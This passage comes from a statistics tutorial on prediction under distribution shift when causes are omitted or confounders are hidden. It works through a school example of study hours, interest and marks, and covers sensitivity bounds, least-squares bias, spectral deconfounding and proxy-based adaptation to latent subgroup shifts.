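|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Hours shift by $t$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sleep | Sleep shifts by $t$ | 1 | $t^2$ | $2 + t^2$ |
| Practice papers | Hours shift by $t$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Practice papers | Papers shift by $t$ | 1 | $t^2$ | $2 + t^2$ |
| Practice papers | Papers become random | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Interest | Hours shift by $t$ | 0.5 | $0.25t^2$ | $1.5 + 0.25t^2$ |
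| Interest | Interest shifts by $t$ | 0.5 | $0.25t^2$ | $1.5 + 0.25t^2$ |
| Teaching | Hours shift by $t$ | $1 + t^2$ | 0 | $2 + t^2$ |
| Teaching | Teaching shifts by $t$ | 1 | $t^2$ | $2 + t^2$ |

When teaching is omitted and the distribution of hours shifts, the regression is still the best prediction from hours, but its risk grows. Kühne and colleagues give the exact risk for an invariant set as the average conditional variance of the outcome given that set. With teaching omitted, the conditional variance depends on hours, so the risk changes when hours shift. This happens even though the transfer bias is zero, which contradicts a general claim by Magliacane and colleagues.

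### The blocking rule

Paths in the causal graph connect the source of a shift, such as a new timetable, to the outcome. The reduced set remains invariant if the retained covariates block all of these paths. A retained covariate blocks a path if it is a link in a chain or a common cause of its two neighbours on that path. A variable where two arrows on a path meet blocks the path unless the regression includes that variable or one of its descendants.

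If the regression leaves out sleep or practice papers, every path from the timetable to the mark still passes through hours as a link in a chain, so including hours blocks them all. But a change in exam time reaches the mark through sleep, and if sleep is left out, nothing in the regression blocks that path.

If interest is left out, including hours opens the path timetable → hours ← interest → mark, because two arrows meet at hours. Once the timetable has added hours for everybody, a student with a given number of hours is likely to be less interested than a student with that number was before. Dropping hours as well does not help, because nothing then blocks the timetable's effect on marks through hours. Without interest, therefore, no set of the remaining covariates is invariant.

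Magliacane and colleagues assume that the source has no direct effect on the outcome. They note that this assumption becomes less restrictive as more of the relevant variables are measured, so omitting a cause makes it more restrictive. If sleep is left out of the graph, for example, a change in exam time looks like a direct intervention on the mark.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, also warn that invariance may fail if some direct causes are missing or if indirect causes take their place. They tested single predictors on gene-knockout data. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, clearly varied more when experimenters had knocked out other genes, but its distribution given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, showed no significant difference with and without the knockouts. For other pairs of genes, they could reject invariance. *Scalable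 Causal Domain Adaptation* (2021) proves that an analyst looking for a set that blocks the shift need only search the outcome's Markov blanket.

### Omitted-variable bias

The slopes of 1, 2 and 1.5 in the first three cases follow from a standard formula. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, write it as

$$b_{\text{short}} = b_{\text{full}} + \gamma\delta.$$

Here $b_{\text{full}}$ is a covariate's coefficient when the regression includes the omitted cause, and $b_{\text{short}}$ is its coefficient without it. $\gamma$ is the omitted cause's coefficient in the full regression. $\delta$ is the covariate's coefficient in a regression of the omitted cause on the retained covariates. Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the bias as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance". The impact, $\gamma$, is 1 in all three cases. The imbalance, $\delta$, is 0 for sleep, 1 for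 practice papers and 0.5 for interest.

The bias is largest for practice papers, but it doesn't raise the risk when the school adds hours, because the papers increase with the hours as they did in training. If a shift instead moves the retained covariate by $t$ and leaves the omitted cause unchanged, the bias adds $(\gamma\delta)^2t^2$ to the risk.

Since the analyst has left the cause out, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are usually unknown, and their size depends on the units of the omitted variable. Cinelli and Hazlett replace them with two shares of variance:

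$$|\gamma\delta| = \sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\,R_X^2}{1 - R_X^2}}\;\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}.$$

$R_Y^2$ is the share of the short regression's residual variance that the omitted cause would explain. $R_X^2$ is the share it explains of the covariate's residual variance after adjusting for the other covariates. The standard deviations of these two residuals, $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_X$, can be estimated from the data.

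### What a sensitivity bound implies for the risk

The square of $\sigma_Y$ is the short regression's risk on the training distribution. Squaring the bias and multiplying by $t^2$ therefore gives the risk after a shift of $t$ in the covariate:

$$\sigma_Y^2\left[1 + \frac{R_Y^2\,R_X^2}{1 - R_X^2}\left(\frac{t}{\sigma_X}\right)^2\right].$$

In the interest example, $R_Y^2 = 1/3$, $R_X^2 = 1/2$, $\sigma_Y^2 = 1.5$ and $\sigma_X^2 = 2$, which gives a risk of $1.5 + 0.25t^2$ as before. Upper limits on the two shares and on the shift $t$ give an upper limit on the risk, but without a limit on the shift, the risk is still unlimited. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) defines a sharp limit as the tightest possible given the assumptions and the data. The upper limit on the risk is sharp when one cause is omitted and conservative when several are.

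The two shares affect the bound differently. $R_Y^2$ cannot exceed 1, so an analyst who knows nothing about it can set it to 1 and still have a finite bound. But the factor $R_X^2/(1 - R_X^2)$ is 1 when $R_X^2$ is 50%, 9 when it is 90% and 99 when it is 99%. The most dangerous missing cause is therefore one that almost determines a retained covariate.

Cinelli and Hazlett set plausible limits on the strength of an omitted variable by comparing it with an observed one. Their example is a study of whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur made people more favourable to peace. The estimated effect is 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its robustness value is 13.9%, meaning that a confounder explaining 13.9% of the residual variance of both injury and attitudes would reduce the estimate to zero. They argue that, within a village, gender was probably the most important influence on who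 was targeted. A confounder as strong as gender would explain 1% of the variation in injury and 12% of the variation in attitudes, and would leave 77% of the estimate. They caution against comparing a confounder with the raw statistics of observed variables, because omitting the confounder distorts those statistics too.

Prediction error can be small even when the robustness value is low. If a continuous covariate had produced the same figures, a confounder strong enough to erase its effect would raise the risk by 2.2% for a shift of one $\sigma_X$ and by 56% for a shift of five $\sigma_X$. A confounder as strong as gender would raise it by 0.12% and 3% for the same shifts. The robustness value depends on how much of the outcome the covariate explains, but the relative rise in risk depends only on the confounder's two shares and the size of the shift.

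*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound to nonlinear models. Many causal quantities are weighted averages of the outcome regression, and omitting a variable causes errors in both the regression and the weights. The bias is the average product of these two errors. The bias can be zero even if the omitted variable is very influential. In the paper's example, $D = U^2$ and $Y = \theta D + U$, where $U$ is standard normal. The omitted $U$ explains all the remaining variation in both $D$ and $Y$, but the coefficient on $D$ is unbiased because $U$ and $U^2$ are uncorrelated. The risk is also unaffected by shifts in $D$.

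### Bounds when the omitted cause shifts

The bound so far holds the omitted cause fixed. If the omitted cause shifts by $t$ and no retained covariate moves with it, the relative rise in risk under the linear model is $R_Y^2(t/\sigma_Z)^2$, where $\sigma_Z$ is the standard deviation of the omitted cause given the retained covariates. This rise does not depend on the omitted cause's imbalance, so a cause whose omission leaves every coefficient unbiased, as with sleep, can still produce a large error.

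Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, bound the loss without assuming linearity. They first reweight the training data to match the new setting on the variables the model observes. The loss in the new setting can exceed the resulting estimate by at most $\rho\,C_Y C_D\,\sigma\nu$. The data determine $\sigma$, the error in predicting the loss from observed variables, and $\nu$, which measures how far those variables have shifted. The other three factors cannot be identified from the data. $C_Y$ measures how much the omitted variables would improve the prediction of the loss, $C_D$ how much they add to the difference between the two settings, and $\rho$ how closely the two resulting errors are related. Lin and colleagues also choose these factors by comparison with observed variables.

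This generality makes the bound loose for large shifts. If all variables in the sleep example are normal, the risk rises by $t^2$ when sleep shifts by $t$, but with $\rho = 1$ the bound is $\sqrt{2(e^{t^2} - 1)}$. At $t = 1$ the bound is 1.9 and the true increase is 1, while at $t = 3$ the bound is 127 and the true increase is 9. The bound uses ratios of probabilities, which become very large when the new data would have been rare in training.

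### Using a correlate as a stand-in

An analyst who cannot measure a cause may have something correlated with it, such as a questionnaire about interest. Suppose the answers are $W = X_2 + \eta$, where $\eta$ is independent noise. Regressing marks on hours and answers reduces the risk but does not remove the bias, since hours still carry information about interest that the answers miss. It also makes the predictions vulnerable to changes in the answers alone. If pupils learn which answers please their teachers, the answers rise by $t$ with no change in interest.

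| Measure of interest | Risk without shift | Added if hours shift by $t$ | Added if answers shift by $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | $0.25t^2$ | 0 |
| Questionnaire, noise s.d. 1 | 1.33 | $0.11t^2$ | $0.11t^2$ |
| Questionnaire, noise s.d. 0.5 | 1.17 | $0.03t^2$ | $0.44t^2$ |
| Exact in training | 1.00 | 0 | $t^2$ |

A more accurate questionnaire protects better against a new timetable, but the regression also gives it more weight, so a change in how pupils answer does more harm. The stand-in is worth including if its equation is less likely to change than the equation for hours. Kühne and colleagues may have found a naturally occurring example in their light-tunnel experiment. Using the light-source settings together with two sensor readings that no intervention touched gave a lower error than using the settings alone. They suspect that the sensors picked up unrecorded background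 lighting.

A cause of the missing variable behaves differently as a stand-in. Suppose sleep depends on when school starts, plus other influences with variance 1. Including the start time protects against changes in the start time, because it blocks their path to the mark. It doesn't protect against a heatwave that shortens everybody's sleep by $t$ hours, which still adds $t^2$ to the risk.

The alternative is to record the missing cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) tests a model trained in West Virginia on data from Maryland, deliberately omitting educational attainment from the covariates. The model does worse in Maryland, and the paper's diagnostic method attributes a substantial part of the loss to a change in the outcome's distribution given the covariates. An analyst who suspected that education was the missing cause could add it to the original training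 data, which the paper notes is often cheaper than collecting enough data from Maryland.

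## Hidden confounding and the bias of least squares

A hidden confounder can make least squares give the wrong coefficients even when the analyst includes every observed parent of the outcome and none of its descendants.

### The bias formula

Take the model from before, $X = A + \eta$ and $Y = \beta^\top X + \xi$, with all variables measured as deviations from their averages. Least squares chooses the coefficients $b$ that leave the prediction error uncorrelated with every covariate. Substituting the equation for $Y$ into that condition gives

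$$\mathrm{Cov}(X)(\beta - b) + \mathrm{Cov}(X, \xi) = 0.$$

The shift $A$ is independent of $\xi$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(X,\xi) = \Sigma_{\eta,\xi}$, and the bias is

$$b_{\text{OLS}} - \beta = \mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\eta,\xi}.$$

In the example with hidden interest, hours have variance 2 and covariance 2 with $\xi = 2H + \varepsilon_Y$. The bias is therefore $2/2 = 1$, which is why the earlier slope was 2 instead of 1.

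The formula does not contain the sample size, so a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around 2. With normal noise, the standard error of the slope is about 0.12 for 100 pupils and 0.012 for 10,000. Testing on held-out pupils from the same school doesn't help either, because the slope of 2 has a lower risk there (3) than the structural slope (5).

If the noise is normal, no analysis of these two variables can reveal the problem, because the equation $Y = 2X + \text{noise}$, with noise variance 3 and no confounder, produces the same joint distribution of hours and marks. The two models differ only in what happens when a school adds $t$ hours, which raises marks by $t$ in the model with the confounder and by $2t$ in the model without it. Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, make the general point that the data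 determine only the sum of $\beta$ and the bias unless the bias has special structure.

The observed parents then need not form an invariant set, as the case of omitted interest showed. Here, after the school adds $t$ hours, the average mark of pupils who study $x$ hours falls from $2x$ to $2x - t$. Methods for covariate shift assume that the outcome's distribution given the covariates stays the same, but Kostin and colleagues point out that it can change in this setting. A user who knows $t$ could predict $2X - t$ and keep the risk at 3. But if hours rose because pupils became more interested, this correction would make the predictions worse.

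### Two biased fits and the structural coefficient

Rothenhäusler and colleagues add an observed source of variation to the example. Let $A$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, for instance because half the schools require one hour more than the average and half require one hour less. Then

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The variance of hours is now 3 and their covariance with $\xi$ is still 2, so least squares has a bias of $2/3$ and gives a slope of 1.67. If an analyst first removes the effect of $A$, which amounts to comparing pupils only with others at the same kind of school, the variance of hours falls back to 2 and the slope rises to 2.

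Now let a new school add $t$ hours to the average, in place of $A$.

| Fit | Slope | Risk after a shift of $t$ | Better than structural for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coefficient | 1 | 5 | |
| Least squares | 1.67 | $3.22 + 0.44t^2$ | $t$ between −2 and 2 |
| Least squares after removing $A$ | 2 | $3 + t^2$ | $t$ between −1.41 and 1.41 |

Adjusting for the type of school does harm in this example because it removes the variation in hours that comes from the timetable, which has nothing to do with interest. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that such adjustment can correct for differences between subpopulations. It would be more useful here if schools with long hours also had better teachers.

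For their test shift of 1.8, the risks are 5 for the structural slope, 4.66 for least squares and 6.24 after removing $A$. A slope of about 1.38 would have risk 4.24. Anchor regression, which a later section covers, is designed to find such intermediate slopes.

The point at which least squares starts to lose does not depend on how strong the confounding is. With a single covariate, let $v$ be its ordinary variance, $s^2$ the variance of the training shifts and $c$ its covariance with $\xi$. The bias is $d = c/(v + s^2)$, and the risk of least squares minus that of the structural coefficient is $d^2(v + t^2) - 2dc$. This is negative as long as

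$$t^2 < v + 2s^2,$$

and $c$ has dropped out. If interest added $4H$ to the mark instead of $2H$, least squares would gain four times as much on unshifted data and lose four times as much under a very large shift, but the threshold would still be 2. To decide between the two fits, the analyst therefore has to compare the coming shift with the variation in the training data. The strength of the confounding determines only how much is at stake.

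### Bias in the coefficient of an unconfounded cause

With several covariates, the inverse covariance matrix in the formula can spread the bias to covariates that have no connection with the confounder. Let $X_2$ be hours of private tuition, which raise both hours of study ($X_1$) and marks:

$$X_1 = X_2 + H + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + X_2 + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Tuition is independent of interest and has variance 1. The bias is

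$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both structural coefficients are 1, but least squares gives 2 for study and 0 for tuition. Among pupils who study equally long, those with more tuition tend to be less interested, and their lower interest cancels the benefit of the tuition in the data. An analyst would wrongly conclude that tuition has no effect beyond making pupils study longer.

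The fitted model has risk 3 on unshifted data, compared with 5 for the structural coefficients. If every pupil gets $t$ more hours of tuition, study also rises by $t$, and both marks and predictions rise by $2t$. The errors in the two coefficients cancel, and the risk stays at 3. If the school adds $t$ hours of study without changing tuition, marks rise by $t$ but predictions rise by $2t$, so the risk is $3 + t^2$. If a lottery makes hours of study independent of tuition and interest but keeps their variance at 3, the risk rises to 9. The structural coefficients have risk 5 in all these cases.

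If tuition had no direct effect on marks, it would play the same role as $A$ in the previous example. Regressing marks on study alone would give a slope of 1.67, and including tuition would give coefficients of 2 for study and −1 for tuition. Adding an unconfounded covariate to a regression can therefore increase the bias in the coefficient of a confounded covariate.

### How far a better predictor can be from the causal function

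Proposition 3.3 of Christiansen and colleagues shows that if a predictor $g$ has a worst-case risk no higher than that of the causal function $f$, the mean squared difference between $g$ and $f$ is at most $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. The proof starts from the earlier split of the risk into three parts. If $D^2$ is the mean squared difference between the two predictions and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\xi$, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product term can lower the risk by at most $2D\sigma$. The risk of $g$ is therefore at least $D^2 + \sigma^2 - 2D\sigma$, while the risk of $f$ is $\sigma^2$ under every intervention. For $g$ to do no worse than $f$, $D^2$ cannot exceed $2D\sigma$, so $D$ is at most $2\sigma$.

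This limit is often far from tight because $\xi$ includes noise that no covariate can predict. In the example with $A$, the limit is 20, but the mean squared difference between least squares and the structural prediction is 2.67 at a shift of 2, where their risks are equal. Without confounding, a predictor that differs from $f$ always has a higher risk than $f$, yet the limit is still four times the noise variance. A sharper version multiplies the limit by $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $\xi$ and the difference in predictions. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.4 for any fixed shift, which lowers the limit from 20 to 8.

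### Wrong guesses about the interventions

By Proposition 3.4, a minimax predictor has worst-case risk no higher than the causal function's on any subset of the interventions it was designed for, but it can do worse than the causal function on other interventions. The guarantee holds on subsets because the causal function was a candidate when the analyst chose the predictor, and the causal function's risk is the same under every intervention.

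How much a wrong guess increases risk depends on what the analyst got wrong. In the example with one covariate, the minimax slope for shifts of up to $K$ in either direction has lower risk than the structural slope until the shift reaches $\sqrt{2 + 2K^2}$, which is at least 41% larger than $K$. An analyst who planned for a shift of up to two hours therefore still has lower risk with the minimax slope if the shift is three hours.

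The analyst has no such margin if they got the direction wrong. Suppose they expect only tuition to change, by any amount. The least-squares coefficients of 2 and 0 are then minimax, since their risk is 3 after every such change and no linear predictor has a lower risk on unshifted data. If the school changes the timetable instead, the least-squares coefficients have a higher risk than the structural ones once the shift passes 1.41 hours, even though the analyst allowed for any change in tuition.

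Proposition 4.2 is the earlier result about interventions that make $X$ a positive multiple of $H$. Christiansen and colleagues prove it for the models

$$H = \sigma\varepsilon_H, \qquad X = \gamma A + \varepsilon_X + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}H, \qquad Y = \beta X + \varepsilon_Y + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}H.$$

The scale $\sigma$ of the confounder cancels, so the training data are the same for every value of $\sigma$. The intervention then sets $X = iH$. A school might, for example, assign hours in proportion to a private score of each pupil's interest, whose spread the analyst doesn't know. With noise variances of 1, a coefficient $b$ has risk

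$$\left[(\beta - b)\,i\sigma + 1\right]^2 + 1.$$

The structural coefficient has risk 2 for every $\sigma$. The table compares it, at $i = 1$, with a coefficient that is too large by 1.

| Unknown scale $\sigma$ | Risk of $\beta$ | Risk of $\beta + 1$ | Best coefficient (risk 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.81 | $\beta + 10$ |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | $\beta + 1$ |
| 10 | 2 | 82 | $\beta + 0.1$ |

The excess over the best attainable risk is unbounded for any coefficient other than $\beta$. This holds even when the training data identify $\beta$ exactly, as they can if $A$ affects $X$. The analyst would then know the structural coefficient but still be unable to find the minimax one.

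The excess is unlimited only because $\sigma$ is unlimited. A coefficient $b$ above $\beta$ does better than the structural one as long as $(b - \beta)i\sigma$ is less than 2, so an analyst with a credible upper limit on $i\sigma$ could safely use a coefficient somewhat above $\beta$. A coefficient below $\beta$ always does worse in this model.

### Spectral deconfounding

Ćevid and colleagues propose a way to recover the structural coefficients $\beta$ without an instrument or an experiment. The method requires many covariates, most with no effect on the outcome, and confounders that each influence many covariates. Then $\beta$ has a few large entries while the bias has many small ones, and the method uses this difference to separate them.

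Bühlmann and Ćevid describe a simple case that shows why the entries are small. Suppose a school has $p$ records of each pupil's effort, such as attendance or library loans, and each record equals the pupil's interest $H$ plus independent noise with variance 1. If interest also adds $2H$ to the mark, the bias in each coefficient is $2/(p+1)$. This bias is 1 with one record and 0.02 with 99, and the length of the whole bias vector shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$.

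Small biases can still add up. With 99 records, least squares has a risk of 1.04 on unshifted data, compared with 5 for the structural coefficients, because a pupil's interest can be inferred almost exactly from all the records together. But if a new policy raises every record by $t$ without changing interest, the biases sum to 1.98 and the risk of least squares becomes $1.04 + 3.92t^2$, which exceeds 5 once $t$ passes about 1.

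The method starts from the singular values of the data matrix, which measure how much the data vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A dense confounder moves many covariates together, which creates a few directions with very large singular values, and the bias vector points mostly along these directions. The Trim transform lowers every singular value above the median to the median and applies the same linear transformation to the outcomes. This greatly reduces the contribution of the bias but preserves most of the contribution of a sparse $\beta$, which is unlikely to lie mainly along those few directions. The analyst then fits the transformed data with the Lasso, a form of least squares that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients.

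A more common approach, principal component adjustment, removes the leading directions entirely. It requires a good estimate of the number of confounders. In Ćevid and colleagues' simulations, it did much worse than the Trim transform when that estimate was wrong, especially when it was too low.

Their main theorem states that the Lasso, applied after a suitable transformation, reaches the same error rate as it would without confounding. It assumes a linear model, jointly normal covariates and confounders, at least as many covariates as observations, and the conditions below.

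- Every confounder must be dense. If one influences only a single covariate, the bias in that covariate's coefficient is large and the method cannot remove it. Bühlmann and Ćevid state this condition in terms of the largest singular value of the covariance between covariates and confounders, but the original proof uses the smallest, which rules out even one such confounder.
- $\beta$ must be sparse, because the Lasso attributes the few large coefficients to the causes.
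- After the transformation, the largest singular value must be at most of order $\sqrt{p}$. Trimming at the median generally ensures this.
- The transformation must not remove too much of the signal from the true causes.

When there are fewer covariates than observations, ordinary least squares gives the same coefficients with or without the transform. The transform still helps the Lasso, but for a fixed number of covariates the Lasso's error does not go to zero as the sample grows. The remaining error shrinks only as the number of covariates increases and the confounding spreads over more of them.

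Ćevid and colleagues simulated 200 observations of 600 covariates, five of them causes, with six hidden confounders by default. The ordinary Lasso had much larger coefficient errors than the Lasso after the Trim transform. When they rotated the bias vector in a random direction without changing its length, the ordinary Lasso improved substantially. Much of its error therefore arose because the bias was aligned with the directions of greatest variation. Without bias, the two methods performed about equally well. The penalty is harder to choose than usual because cross-validation measures prediction error on the confounded data and so tends to select too weak a penalty.

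They also applied the method to the activity of 14,713 genes in 491 samples of human muscle tissue. The data include 65 proxies for hidden confounders. For each of 500 randomly chosen genes, they selected the genes that best predicted its activity, once from the original data and once after regressing out proxies. The two selections were more similar under the Trim transform than under the ordinary Lasso. This is evidence that the transform reduces the influence of confounders, but it does not establish that the selected genes are causes. The comparison also did not measure prediction error under a shift.

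If the confounding is strong but not dense, Bühlmann and Ćevid expect the transform to remove only part of the bias. The covariates and the outcome alone then do not determine $\beta$, so the analyst needs something else, such as an observed variable $A$ that shifts the covariates from outside.

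## Shifts that act on the hidden confounder

An observed exogenous variable that shifts the covariates can be used to identify the structural coefficient, but even the exact coefficient protects only against interventions on the covariates. When the hidden confounder shifts, the structural coefficient can have a higher risk than a biased one.

### A rise in interest

In the example with $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, suppose that a new school has $A = 0$ and attracts pupils whose interest is $t$ higher on average. Average hours then rise by $t$ and average marks by $3t$. The equation for the mark is unchanged, and an extra hour still adds one mark. But pupils who study $x$ hours are now more interested on average than before, so their average mark rises from $2x$ to $2x + t$. The causal guarantee assumes that $\xi = 2H + \varepsilon_Y$ does not shift, but here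 it rises by $2t$ on average.

The prediction error of a slope $b$ is $(3-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$, so its risk is

$$(3-b)^2(1+t^2) + (1-b)^2 + 1.$$

| Fit | Slope | Risk when interest rises by $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coefficient | 1 | $5 + 4t^2$ |
| Least squares | 1.67 | $3.22 + 1.78t^2$ |
| Least squares after removing $A$ | 2 | $3 + t^2$ |
| Slope with constant risk | 3 | 5 |

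The structural coefficient is the worst of the first three for every $t$. A slope of 3 has constant risk when interest shifts because it attributes the whole effect of interest to hours. If the timetable instead adds $t$ hours, the risk of that slope becomes $5 + 4t^2$, the same as the structural coefficient's risk when interest rises by $t$.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an example where the analyst knows the direct causal effect exactly. When they shift the hidden confounder, the direct effect predicts worse than both versions of least squares, with and without removing $A$, at every size of shift. Anchor regression does slightly worse than both for small shifts but better for medium and large ones. It can protect against shifts in $H$ only if the anchor also moved $H$ in training, so it would not help in the school example, where $A$ moves only hours and the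 method pulls the slope towards 1.

The best slope also depends on how much the confounder varies in the test data. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams et al., 2021) gives a medical example of a confounder, in which smoking habits or socioeconomic status affect both current health and a later outcome. In the school example with $A = 0$, the best slope is $1 + 2v/(1+v)$ when interest has variance $v$. This equals the structural coefficient, 1, if all pupils are equally interested, and approaches 3 as the variance grows.

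The corrected prediction was $2X - t$ for a new timetable, but it is $2X + t$ when interest rises. Data on hours alone are not enough to tell which one applies. A questionnaire about interest would help, because its answers change when interest rises but not when the timetable changes. A noisy measurement of a hidden variable, such as this questionnaire, is called a proxy.

### Hidden groups whose proportions change

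The confounder may also be membership of a hidden group. Suppose that pupils are either keen ($U = 1$) or not ($U = 0$), that 80% of keen pupils and 20% of the others study long hours ($X = 1$), and that the probability of passing the exam is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X, U) = 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.6U.$$

When half of all pupils are keen, 20% of those with short hours are keen, so the right prediction for pupils with short hours is $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.22$. In a school where 90% are keen, 69% of the pupils with short hours are keen, so the right prediction for them is about 0.52. For pupils with long hours, the right prediction rises from 0.78 to 0.88.

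*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) calls this a latent subgroup shift. The proportions of the groups change, but within each group all other variables keep the same distribution.

Two standard corrections fail here. Covariate-shift methods assume that the relation between hours and results is fixed, so they leave the prediction for short hours at 0.22, which is about 0.30 too low. Label-shift methods assume that the distribution of the covariates given the outcome is fixed. In the training school, 78% of pupils who pass and 22% of those who fail study long hours. In the new school, 74% of all pupils study long hours, so a label-shift method estimates that 93% will pass, when the true figure is 79%. Its prediction for short hours is 0.79, which is about 0.27 too high. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the errors of both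 corrections and show that they remain even with unlimited data.

The right correction is simple if the training data record who is keen. With $p$ for training probabilities and $q$ for those in the new school,

$$q(Y \mid X) \propto \sum_u p(Y \mid X, u)\, p(u \mid X)\, \frac{q(u)}{p(u)}.$$

We can work out the new proportions from hours alone, because 74% of pupils study long hours only if 90% are keen. Keen pupils then get a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and the others a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. Among pupils with short hours, the training shares of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31% and give the prediction of 0.52. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that an organization may have a sensitive attribute in its training data but not when it uses the model, and that this formula needs no retraining for each new setting. The formula assumes that only the proportions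 of keen and other pupils have changed. If a new timetable had instead raised the share of long hours to 74%, the formula would make the same correction, and the result would be wrong.

### Recovering unrecorded groups

When the groups aren't recorded, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use two more variables, both needed only in training. The first, a proxy $W$, depends on the group and is otherwise unrelated to the other variables. In the school, it could be a pupil's answer when asked whether they enjoy the subject. The second, a concept $C$, carries the whole effect of $X$ on the outcome within each group. It could be a teacher's assessment of how much a pupil has learned, provided that hours affect the result in no other way.

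For discrete variables the method works as follows.

1. Take pupils with the same value of $C$ and tabulate the joint probabilities of $X$ and $W$. Make a second table that counts only those who passed. Each hidden group contributes the same pattern to both tables, but in the second table its contribution is multiplied by its probability of passing.
2. Multiply the second table by the inverse of the first and compute the eigenvectors. These separate the groups' patterns and reveal how each group answers the question, that is, $p(W \mid U)$.
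3. Use the answers at each value of $X$ to work out $p(U \mid X)$ and then $p(Y \mid X, U)$.
4. Infer the new proportions from unlabelled values of $X$ in the new setting and apply the formula above.

The method recovers the groups but not their labels, which does not matter because the formula sums over the groups. $X$ and $W$ need at least as many categories as there are groups, and every group in the new setting must also occur in training. Groups with the same value of $C$ must differ in their probability of passing, or the second step cannot separate them. The analyst usually cannot test these assumptions because the groups are hidden.

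Alabdulmohsin and colleagues simulated a group whose share rises from 10% to 90%. With discrete variables, adaptation reduced the root-mean-square error of the predicted probabilities from 0.194 to 0.056. With continuous variables, they used a neural network designed around the same causal graph and measured how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The network scored 0.81, compared with 0.69 for an unadapted model and 0.92 for one trained on labelled data from the new setting. Covariate-shift weighting scored 0.33, worse than guessing. A continuous version of the eigenvector method did worse than the unadapted model when the proxy was very noisy.

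### Adapting without recovering the groups

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) uses a bridge function, which avoids the need to estimate anything about the groups. A bridge function is a function of the proxy whose average within each group equals that group's average outcome. Suppose 80% of keen pupils and 20% of the others say they enjoy the subject ($W = 1$). For pupils with short hours, $W - 0.1$ is a bridge function because it averages 0.7 among the keen and 0.1 among the rest, which are their probabilities of passing. Since the averages agree in each group, they agree in every mixture of groups. In the new school, 62% of pupils with short hours say they enjoy the subject, so the prediction is $0.62 - 0.1 = 0.52$.

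Two training schools with different proportions of keen pupils are enough to find the bridge function. Where half the pupils are keen, 32% of those with short hours enjoy the subject and 22% pass. Where a fifth are keen, the figures are 24% and 14%. The straight line through these two points gives the function, and the new school lies on the same line.

This version generally needs at least as many training domains as groups, and at least as many proxy categories as groups. The analyst must observe $X$, $W$ and $Y$ in each training domain, and $X$ and $W$ in a sample from the new setting. If a concept $C$ is available, one training domain is enough, but the sample from the new setting must also include $C$.

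The version with a concept also works when the confounder is continuous, as long as the observed variables vary enough with it. Without a concept, no finite number of domains is enough in general. Tsai and colleagues give an example with $k$ training domains in which the bridge function's error varies with the confounder like a cosine wave. The error averages to zero in every training domain, so the function fits all of them exactly, but the error averages one half in the next domain.

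Tsai and colleagues also tested both versions on chest X-rays, predicting whether the radiologist had reported no finding. They resampled the data to change how the outcome was related to the patient's sex. The radiology report served as the concept and the patient's age as the proxy. Adaptation with the concept recovered much of the performance of a model trained on the new distribution. Adaptation from two training domains without the concept did no better than similar methods that used only the training domains. They suggest that the domains may have been too few or too similar. The parameter they varied was 0.1 in one domain and 0.2 in the other, and a line through two nearby points extrapolates badly when the points contain sampling error.

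### One expert for each group

The method in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) does not require a concept. Training requires $X$, $Y$ and one discrete proxy. Several training sources can replace the proxy, and only one of them needs outcomes. In the new setting, the method needs only $X$.

A neural network first splits the relation between $X$ and the proxy into $p(U \mid X)$ and $p(W \mid U)$. The analyst then trains a mixture of experts, in which each expert predicts the outcome for one group and a gate weights the experts by $p(U \mid X)$. In the new setting, the experts stay fixed. The method estimates the new group proportions from unlabelled covariates and reweights the gate with the formula above.

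Many splits fit the training data equally well, so the method also assumes that each group has a share of at least $\eta > 1/2$ at some value of $X$. Prashant and colleagues show that the error in the recovered shares is at most of order $(1-\eta)/(2\eta-1)$, which is zero when $\eta = 1$. They choose among the splits by adding a penalty that favours groups with less extreme distributions of the proxy.

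In the school example $\eta$ is only 0.8, and this penalty selects the wrong split. Of the pupils with short hours 32% enjoy the subject, and of those with long hours 68% do. Splitting the pupils by hours therefore fits the data, and it gives group rates less extreme than the true 20% and 80%, so the penalty favours it. Under this split hours determine the group exactly, and the method would leave the prediction at 0.22.

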